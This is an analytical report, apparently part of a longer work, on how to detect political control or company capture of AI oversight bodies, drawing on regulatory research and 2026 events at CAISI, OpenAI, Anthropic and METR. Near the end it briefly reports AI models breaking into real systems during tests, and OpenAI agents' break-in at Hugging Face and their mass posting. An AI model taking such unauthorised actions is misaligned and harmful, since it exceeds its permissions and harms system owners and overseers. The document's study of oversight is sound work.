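The kind of violation matters because a regulator could build a long record of small fines for paperwork without ever questioning whether a developer's safety claims were true. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the state laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Many early violations may therefore be late or incomplete documents.

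Even good records will provide little evidence at first, because few companies develop the most advanced models. If a regulator opens four cases a year on average, it will open two or fewer in about one year out of four by chance alone. A drop from four cases to two is therefore very weak evidence that anything has changed.

### Testing the same model twice

Two testing centres could copy the bank study by judging the same AI models. Both should test the same version of a model instead of taking turns as the bank examiners did. A developer may replace its model between turns, and a worse result might then come from a more dangerous model rather than a stricter centre. The centres should also use the same grading scale and submit their results before seeing each other's.

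The bank study is another reason to avoid having regulators take turns. When state and federal examiners switched from examining banks at the same time to alternating, ratings became more lenient than at similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that sharing oversight with a softer regulator weakened the stricter one's control.

Suppose two centres grade the same 20 models. They agree on ten, and Centre A is stricter on nine of the other ten. If the centres were equally strict, a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would happen only about 2% of the time. If they disagreed on just three models and Centre A was stricter on all three, the figure would be 25%, so chance could easily explain the difference.

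A reliable gap between the two centres' grades would still need explaining. Centre A might have better engineers, so the centres should exchange test logs afterwards and check whether Centre B missed something or saw it and gave it less weight. Faults that others find after release would help show which centre was right. If Centre B were softer on only one developer's models, or became softer after that developer began hiring Centre B's staff, favouritism would be more plausible than a lack of skill. But if both centres depended on the same developer for access and both went easy on it, their grades would match and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

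## What are the signs of political control over a public AI testing body?

Comparing two testing centres' grades helps outsiders only if both centres are free to publish them. A public centre often needs its government's permission to publish, and the government usually also appoints its head and sets its budget. Governments exert political control through these ordinary powers, so it can begin without anyone breaking a rule. Researchers have studied political control mainly in central banks and telecoms regulators, by scoring how much independence the law grants these bodies and recording what governments do in practice.

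### Scoring legal protection

In their influential 1992 paper, *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, the economists Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored 16 features of the central bank laws of 72 countries, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The features covered how a governor gets and loses the job, who sets monetary policy, what goals the bank must pursue and how much it may lend to the government.

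The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi adapted this method to regulators. *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, from 2005, compares them across 17 countries and seven sectors. His index averages five scores: the position of the agency's head, the position of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its control over its money and organisation, and its powers to regulate.

Suppose an AI testing centre is scored from 0 to 1 on five aspects of its independence. It scores 0.9 for the status of its director, who by law has a six-year term and can be dismissed by ministers only for misconduct. It scores 0.8 for its board and 0.6 for its relations with government, but only 0.1 for its finances, because the ministry sets its budget every year, and 0.1 for its powers, because it cannot issue binding decisions. The average of 0.5 makes it easy to miss the weak point, that a minister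 who cannot dismiss the director at will can still halve her budget. The low score for powers is also misleading, since a testing centre may lack them simply because nobody intended it to regulate.

### Counting how often the head changes

Cukierman and his co-authors also counted how many times each country had replaced its central bank governor:

turnover rate = changes of governor ÷ years observed

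Between 1950 and 1989, the turnover rate of central bank governors ranged from about 0.03 a year in Iceland to 0.93 in Argentina, where a governor lasted little more than a year on average. "Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes" suggests that a rate above roughly 0.2 to 0.25 points to dependence. Above that rate, governors serve for less time than a typical government, so each government can expect to appoint its own.

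Argentina also shows that legal protection and turnover can give conflicting evidence of independence. Its law gave central bank governors a four-year term, but by custom they offered to resign when the government or even the finance minister changed. Scores based on the law miss such customs. Low turnover doesn't prove independence either, since a governor who always does what the minister wants may keep the job for decades. And some governors leave for reasons unrelated to politics, such as retirement, illness or better-paid work.

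In industrial countries, central banks with stronger legal protection tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries, legal protection did not predict inflation, but high turnover of central bank governors was associated with high inflation. This makes turnover one of the few signs of political control that researchers have linked to an outcome the public cares about.

However, the link between governor turnover and inflation is weaker evidence than it looks. Jakob de Haan and Willem Kooi found in 2000 that it depended on including countries with very high inflation. In 2008, Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and de Haan used data on 137 countries to show that high inflation makes a central bank governor more likely to lose the job. A run of departures may therefore follow bad policy as well as precede it.

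The timing of a departure helps show whether it was political. In 1995 Cukierman and Webb proposed a measure of central banks' "political vulnerability", the share of political transitions that were soon followed by the departure of the central bank governor. If the governor leaves within six months of six out of ten transitions, vulnerability is 60%. Departures due to retirement or illness should not cluster after political transitions.

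Studies differ on how much legal protection matters to a regulator's independence. Martino Maggetti compared 16 western European regulators in 2007 and found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. *Shall the Law Set Them Free?*, a 2013 paper by Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop, found that regulators with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice. Both findings can be true, since a protection may help on average and still fail in a particular agency.

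### When the government owns the company

Telecoms regulation offers a direct test of whether political control changes decisions. The regulator controls the fee that a new phone company pays the old monopoly to complete calls to the monopoly's customers. If the new company charges 4 cents a minute for calls, raising the fee from 1 cent to 2 cuts what it keeps from 3 cents to 2.

Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman studied these fees from 1997 to 2003 in the 15 countries that then made up the EU. *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (2006) found higher fees where the state owned more of the old monopoly. Governments seem to have influenced regulators to favour companies in which they had a large stake. The effect of state ownership was smaller where the regulator had more protection from the government.

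Countries that sold their phone companies early may also have favored competition more, so ownership might not explain the whole difference. Still, the study links legal protection to specific decisions rather than to a general outcome such as inflation. It also shows why political control and industry capture can be hard to tell apart. The old monopoly benefited from high fees, but the pressure to keep them high may have come from a finance ministry that owned its shares.

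Miguel Ángel Montoya and Francesc Trillas measured how independent telecoms regulators in Latin America and the Caribbean were in law and in practice, including by counting how often regulators left office. Their 2007 study reported some association between independence and the spread of telephone lines. This association is harder to interpret than Edwards and Waverman's result, because a politically stable country may keep its regulators longer and also attract more investment in telephones.

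### Officials who avoid complaints

The head of an oversight body may also become cautious without being ordered to. Clare Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, from 2009, examines the commissions that regulate electricity prices in US states. When a utility's costs fall, the commission should review its prices and cut them. But if it does, the company will complain loudly and may expose the commission's mistakes. If the commission does nothing, households overpay and few notice. An official who will soon need a reappointment or a new job has the most to fear from such complaints.

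Leaver found that commissions with longer terms held more reviews, and that households in their states had lower electricity bills. The theory of capture predicts the opposite, because officials who stay longer have more time to build a cosy relationship with the utility. States with long terms may differ in other ways, but the result is a reason not to treat a soft decision as proof that industry arranged it.

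A testing centre's director could face the same choice when deciding how harsh to make a report. The developer will object to a harsh report at once, and a minister who has just praised the developer's investment may object too. A mild report draws no complaint unless the model later causes harm, and by then another director may be in charge. If Leaver is right, an acting head whom the government can replace at any time has a particularly strong reason to avoid complaints.

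### A director dropped within days

The US government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). NIST (2025) described the renamed centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI.

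In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Washington Post and are quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). They said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic. MeriTalk, a trade publication, cites the Post as reporting that the White House removed him after realising he had worked there.

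Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" for refusing to drop contract terms that restricted the use of its model in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

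The Commerce Department's version is milder. Mitchell's sources, also unnamed, said Burns was still completing the hiring formalities when the department picked someone else. An official thanked him and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Nobody has given the reason on the record. Burns's past job could have created an ordinary conflict of interest, since reviewers sometimes go easy on a former employer, but the centre could have addressed that by not letting him work on Anthropic's models.

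His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. In early May, soon after Fall took over, the centre signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre was gaining access to companies while its own leadership was unsettled.

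### The halt to public reports

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before wider release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA would run classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. According to the Brennan Center, the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, would only be consulted on the design of those tests.

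A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Those sources named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. At the time, there was growing worry that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In its only on-the-record statement, the White House referred to "a whole-of-government effort" and gave no reason for the pause.

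A testing centre can be justified in keeping some details secret, because a report that describes how a model broke into a network might help someone else do it. But the centre can usually leave out such details and still publish its overall finding, so a halt to all reports would need another explanation. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter dated 30 June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He noted that its earlier reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

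The halt was not complete. In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and NIST published the preliminary results on its website. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cites this assessment but complains that the centre no longer publishes on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). The administration's own 2025 AI plan had directed the centre to study both. Outsiders would need a list of every finished assessment, published or not, to learn whether the government had suppressed certain subjects or certain companies' results.

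### A second departure

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after he took over. The Commerce Department confirmed this on the record to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) and named NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head. Nobody gave a reason, according to Collins (2026) in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*. An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, but in April the department had announced Fall as "the next Director" without calling him interim. Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House had forced out both men, but the public evidence does not settle whether it forced out Fall.

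The centre's directors have turned over very fast by Cukierman's measure. The first, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, within weeks of the change of president. Counting Burns and Fall, three directors left in the centre's first three years. That is one a year, close to Argentina's rate. If Burns never properly held the post, the rate is about 0.67 a year, still far above the 0.25 threshold.

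Three years is a short record, though. If a body's heads left at random once every four years on average, it would lose two or more in three years about 17% of the time and three or more about 4% of the time, so it matters considerably whether Burns counts. Cukierman and Webb's vulnerability measure would also count Kelly's exit, but many senior US officials leave when the presidency changes, even at bodies whose findings nobody interferes with.

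The department told Axios in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November. A vacancy can be a more useful sign than a resignation, because observers can see it every day and the government can end it whenever it likes. The longer the vacancy lasts, the less plausible it is that the search alone explains the delay.

### Closer to the White House

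The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. Around the start of November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House cyber office had since declined to hand over key documents. The evidence for this refusal is a letter that the non-profit shared with the news site, so it is better documented than most of what reporters have learned about the centre.

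In September an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Because the order covered the whole executive branch, this second renaming is little evidence of pressure on the centre specifically.

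On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. The Information cited an unnamed White House official, who blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and an unnamed senior Commerce official, who said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre. If that is right, the White House gained a role in running the centre at about the time Burns lost his job, and before the halt to public reports.

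On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. ABC News carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It relies on two unnamed former officials and may describe the same arrangement as the October report. The White House did not answer specific questions about it. An informal reporting line is hard for outsiders to monitor because it changes no law, budget or organisation chart, so it would not affect legal scores like Gilardi's.

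### The British institute as a comparison

The AI Security Institute began in the same month as the American centre and, like it, sits inside a government department. Neither has its own law protecting its head, so both would score low on an index of formal independence. Still, their governments have treated them differently.

| | CAISSI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Burns dropped in April 2026, Fall gone in July, and an acting head since | An interim director in 2025, with a vice-chair promoted from within in September 2026 |
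| Annual budget | $10 million | About eight times as much |
| Public reports | Officials ordered a halt in June 2026, though at least one joint report followed | Continued to publish in 2026 |
| Name | Changed in 2025 and 2026 | Changed from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025 |

Both governments have renamed their centres and relied on a temporary head, and the British institute's vice-chair also advises her government, so these signs are weak evidence of political control by themselves. The sudden decision to drop Burns and the order to stop publishing are stronger evidence because they are clearer differences between the two countries.

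The centre's budget gap is weaker evidence of political control than it seems. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, so its funding was just as low under President Biden. A government that wanted to punish the centre could have cut its budget. Low funding does weaken an overseer's bargaining position, however. In July the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte said the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, though his bill to establish it in law offers $20 million.

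### The case for being close to power

Some people welcome the move towards the White House because it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reports. The executive order had given the classified cyber tests to other agencies. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed this duplicated CAISI's work. A small unit deep inside the Commerce Department could lose work to other agencies more easily than one whose leaders work beside the president's advisers.

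Kratsios told a House committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", and said it is hard to recruit testers who could earn more in industry. A centre might do more good by persuading the White House to delay one dangerous release than by publishing ten reports that nobody acts on. Budd argued that the centre and the NSA would help developers more by working together.

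Outsiders could not see such a success. If the centre gives its advice in private and publishes little, they cannot tell whether the White House follows it. The budget would be easier to check. A larger request for the centre would support the optimists' case, and another year at $10 million would count against it. Obernolte's bill might also help, because a centre with its own statute would be harder for one administration to absorb. The evidence from telecoms suggests that such legal protection can matter, though Argentina's governors show that a fixed term gives little protection if everyone expects the holder to resign.

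### Control by politicians or capture by industry?

The events of 2026 fit political control well. The people who reportedly removed Burns, stopped the reports and drew the centre's leaders closer all worked for the president or his cabinet. Much of this comes from unnamed sources, and accounts differ on whether Burns had properly taken up the post, but the vacancy and Fall's short tenure are not disputed.

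Capture, as Carpenter and Moss define it, would also require that industry meant to weaken the centre and acted to do so. The public evidence mostly suggests otherwise. OpenAI called for the government to strengthen the centre in the week before the halt became public. Burns's removal, if it hurt any company, hurt a leading developer's standing with the government. Reports on flaws in Chinese models had given American developers some free publicity, which they lost when the reports stopped. The Brennan Center reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to its newest models, apparently after a tip from another company. An administration acting for AI developers as a group would be unlikely to do that.

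Industry may still have gained, because developers no longer have to fear that the centre will publish an embarrassing result. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might now soften its findings to suit developers. OpenAI's support could be self-interested, since it may prefer a friendly federal tester with no powers to strict state laws. The best evidence of industry influence concerns the executive order. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for testing. According to press reports cited by the Brennan Center, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, helped persuade the president to hold the order back, and dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. That would be influence over how long the government has to test a model, but it isn't evidence of who wanted the centre's reports stopped.

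Political control can also end up serving industry, as it did when European governments owned phone companies. A government can have a stake in an AI developer's success without owning shares in it. It may want the company's data centres, its help in defence or, as the Brennan Center warns, its donations. If a president decides who runs the testing centre, every developer has a reason to lobby him instead of the testers.

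A letter or meeting note from before June in which a developer asked officials to stop the reports would be evidence that this has happened at CAISSI. So would draft findings that became milder after they reached the White House, especially if the changes favoured companies on good terms with the president. In August, Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the removals, the block on reports and the reported deletion of documents about its testing agreements with companies. A full answer could help show whether the administration wanted secrecy for its own reasons or was granting a developer's request.

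## What are the signs that a company controls its safety board or outside evaluators?

A developer has much the same power over its safety board and third-party evaluators as a government has over a public testing centre. It appoints the board, grants the evaluators access and can often read reports before anyone else. It may never need to suppress a finding, because it can decide beforehand who examines what, and for how long.

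### How a company can steer an overseer

Suppose a developer invites an outside team to review its claim that a new model is safe. It gives the team summaries but no raw logs, lets it interview two engineers with their manager in the room, and allows ten days for the work. The team could report everything it found and still miss the most serious problem. Each way a company can control a review produces different warning signs.

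| What the company controls | How this can soften the findings | What an outsider can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Strict members lose their places | Who chooses and dismisses members, and who left after a dispute |
| Access to models and staff | The overseer never sees the worst evidence | A list of what it asked for and did not get |
| Time | The overseer skips slow or difficult checks | The days allowed and the period the data cover |
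| Confidentiality terms | Members cannot discuss what they saw | The terms themselves, and whether past decisions ever become public |
| Review before publication | The company deletes or tones down passages | A statement of any veto, deletions and changes |

Outsiders can see most of these traces only if the company or the overseer publishes them. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report. One covered the report as METR first received it, and the other accounted for corrections Anthropic planned to make, so readers can see what changed. For example, METR had found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no". Changes made before publication can improve both the report and the review, so they are a bad sign only if they consistently favour the company.

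### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The best-documented case of oversight from inside a company comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new aircraft design, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this role. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from a sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

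Under an older system, the FAA appointed such engineers itself, and they reported to the FAA. From 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, said there were signs of undue pressure on these employees during the 737 MAX programme. It also found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it properly.

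*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the majority staff of the US House transportation committee, cites a November 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees who answered perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found a record of a 2013 discussion in which Boeing staff feared that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed.

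The FAA had meanwhile delegated more of the work to Boeing. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing's representatives were at first responsible for 28 of the project's 87 certification plans (32%), and by November 2016 for 79 of 91 (87%). An outsider with access to these figures could have seen the share rise. But a regulator may also delegate more as it comes to understand a design, and it delegates work on aircraft that turn out to be safe. A separate expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended the delegation system in January 2020.

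The staff survey looks like a better warning sign, because Boeing ran it four months before the FAA certified the aircraft and almost two years before the first crash. But the public learned of it only after the crashes, and without similar surveys from other manufacturers, nobody can say whether 39% was unusual. AI developers could commission an outsider to survey their safety staff every year and publish the results, so that the public could at least see trends.

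Congress changed the law in December 2020 to give the FAA a say over each individual who acts on its behalf, and to forbid companies from interfering with their work. A panel of experts reviewed Boeing's reforms in 2024 and found that a new reporting structure had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But Boeing still employed the people who did this work for the FAA, so it could punish them through their pay or by ranking them higher for layoffs.

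### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Company directors are supposed to supervise the chief executive, who often has a say in choosing them. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), the economists Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen measured how much of a board had arrived under the current chief executive:

co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

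If five of a board's eight directors joined after the chief executive took office, co-option is 62.5%. Another version weights directors by years of service, to account for newcomers having less influence. If those five have served 10 years in total and the other three have served 30, co-option is only 25%.

Coles, Daniel and Naveen applied the measure to large US companies between 1996 and 2010. Boards with more co-option were less likely to replace a chief executive who performed badly. They also paid the chief executive more, without tying the pay more closely to results, and their companies invested more. The usual measure of independence counts all directors without other ties to the company. It explained these results less well than a measure that counted only those who had also joined before the chief executive.

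A successful chief executive will stay for years and outlast many directors, so high co-option might reflect good performance. The researchers adjusted for the chief executive's time in the job. They also used new stock exchange rules that required some companies to add independent directors, which raised co-option for reasons unrelated to performance. But they studied dismissals, pay and investment, and nobody has shown that co-option predicts lax decisions about safety.

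The measure is also uninformative at a company whose founder still runs it. Nearly every director at Anthropic or Meta arrived with or after the chief executive, so co-option is close to 100% however independent the directors are. At such companies, it is more useful to ask who chose each director and who can remove them.

### OpenAI's safety committee

When OpenAI reorganised its Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, the committee had four members, including its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Three of the four had joined OpenAI's board after Sam Altman became chief executive in 2019, so co-option was 75%. The exception was Adam D'Angelo, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within five days, and the other three directors left the board. This episode is stronger evidence about the power of removal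 than the 75% figure, because later directors could see that people who opposed Altman could lose their seats.

The committee's formal position improved in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee can require safety measures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits. Kolter may observe meetings of the company's board but does not sit on it. But most of the foundation's other directors sat on both boards. The foundation's wealth also consisted mainly of its stake of about 26% in the company, so it would lose money if delaying a release lowered the company's value.

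As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of the committee stopping a release. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed a model whose weights it planned to publish. Altman said it needed more safety tests, but he did not say whether the committee had asked for them. In a September 2026 letter to Altman, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked whether the company or its board had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

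A committee that never blocks anything may be powerless, but it may also get its way in private or have had no good reason to object. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which is true without revealing technical secrets. For instance, it could report that its committee reviewed 12 releases in a year, asked for changes to four and delayed one.

### Anthropic's trust and Meta's board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company by electing directors, and it does not approve individual models. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company chose the first trustees in 2023, and trustees now choose their own successors after consulting it. The trust appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, to Anthropic's board in May 2025. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's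 appointees now formed a majority of the board. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, became a trustee in June 2025, and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026.

The trust's power to choose a majority of Anthropic's directors is strong on paper, because that majority can overrule or replace the chief executive. But the company's rules let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust does not appear to have publicly blocked or reversed a decision, or removed a director. The first real evidence of its independence would probably be a director voting against the founders on an important matter and keeping their seat.

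Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, has reversed many of Meta's decisions to remove or keep particular posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta must comply with the board's rulings unless doing so would break the law. In the first set of rulings, in January 2021, the board overturned Meta in four of five cases. Meta helps select the board's members, but trustees cannot remove a member because of a ruling. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. It therefore cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes, though it can decide not to add more.

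The board's weakness is that its binding powers are narrow, and Meta can reject its advice on wider policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. In April the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily, but it could not reverse them. Its remit has since grown slightly, and in January 2026 it took its first case about a permanent account ban. Meta's board would rank far above the other two by number of reversals, although it has no say over whether Meta releases an AI model.

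### What METR could publish about Anthropic

An outside evaluator has no vote, so its influence depends on what it can learn and publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe hidden tendencies to act against people's intentions across many situations. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) judged that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

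The three reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders cannot check this conclusion because they cannot see those examples. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or delete any part of it, and did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after Anthropic commented, and say the changes did not alter any conclusion.

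Around the same time, Anthropic offered METR better terms. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto over their publications. It can require deletions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion is justified.

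METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported no important deletions beyond those it noted in the text. Later that year, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The most likely reason for the difference is that METR had by then seen far more of what Anthropic considered secret. An evaluator shown only summaries without secrets will have nothing deleted, so the number of deletions is a poor sign of control unless we also know how much the evaluator saw.

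A gap between the public and private versions of a claim is more informative. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate, but it implied a speedup further below two than Anthropic thought it might be.

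### Why the companies want secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information about safety: some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company told METR that the deletions in November were meant to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information can serve the public as well as Anthropic, because a faster race might leave every developer less time for safety work. It is also convenient for the company, since facts about its fastest progress may be the ones that would most alarm outsiders.

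In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. If an evaluator publishes only its verdict, she writes, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and companies can more easily get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Where secrecy is necessary, METR has partly made up for it by listing the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. In an earlier review, METR (2026) also read the passages Anthropic had deleted and judged them against four criteria.

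Giving outside evaluators access can be useful even when the public sees little of the result. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. While gathering records to share with METR, the company noticed a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

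### METR's critics

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Anthropic can end METR's access when it likes, whereas the resident bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares METR have legal authority over the banks. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw.

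The criticism about authority is hard to answer. METR's position is almost the reverse of that of Boeing's representatives, who had legal powers but were paid by the company. METR lacks such powers, but it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. The social ties raise concerns about what Kwak calls cultural capture, but the field is so small that most evaluators, strict or lenient, probably know people at the companies. Business ties are easier to check. For example, Anthropic also uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and the two companies had announced a commercial partnership in December 2025.

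### A narrow audit and three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which it disclosed in July 2026. Senator Blumenthal's office cites a New York Times report that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, supplied data from only one week and limited other access. Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. Even honest investigators could not have seen the full extent of such activity in one week of data. In a separate letter, Representative Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for.

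METR published its report on the incident in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It described this as a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

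Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

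Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about confidential information while helping an evaluator. To judge between them, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rules allowed, and how OpenAI treated staff who had shared similar material for other purposes. If OpenAI had only warned those staff, the researchers' account would be more plausible.

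The dismissals came too late to affect METR's August report, but they could affect the next one, whatever OpenAI's motive was. The researchers warned that colleagues might now be afraid to speak freely, and the Boeing survey shows that such fear can be common well before outsiders learn of it. An evaluator could test for this fear by recording how many employees agree to be interviewed and whether they say less than before the dismissals.

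### Does published criticism prove independence?

An evaluator's public criticism of a company is some evidence that the company does not control it, but does not prove it. METR, for example, has criticised Anthropic in public several times. A company that controlled its evaluator might still allow some criticism, because a report full of praise would not be convincing. It could let through complaints about method and block the few findings that might delay a release.

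A lack of criticism from an evaluator is stronger evidence of company control than criticism is of independence. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 90% of independent evaluators and 60% of controlled ones publish a serious criticism in a given year. If we initially think an evaluator is equally likely to be either, a criticism raises the chance that it is independent from 50% to only 60%, while a year without any criticism lowers it to 20%.

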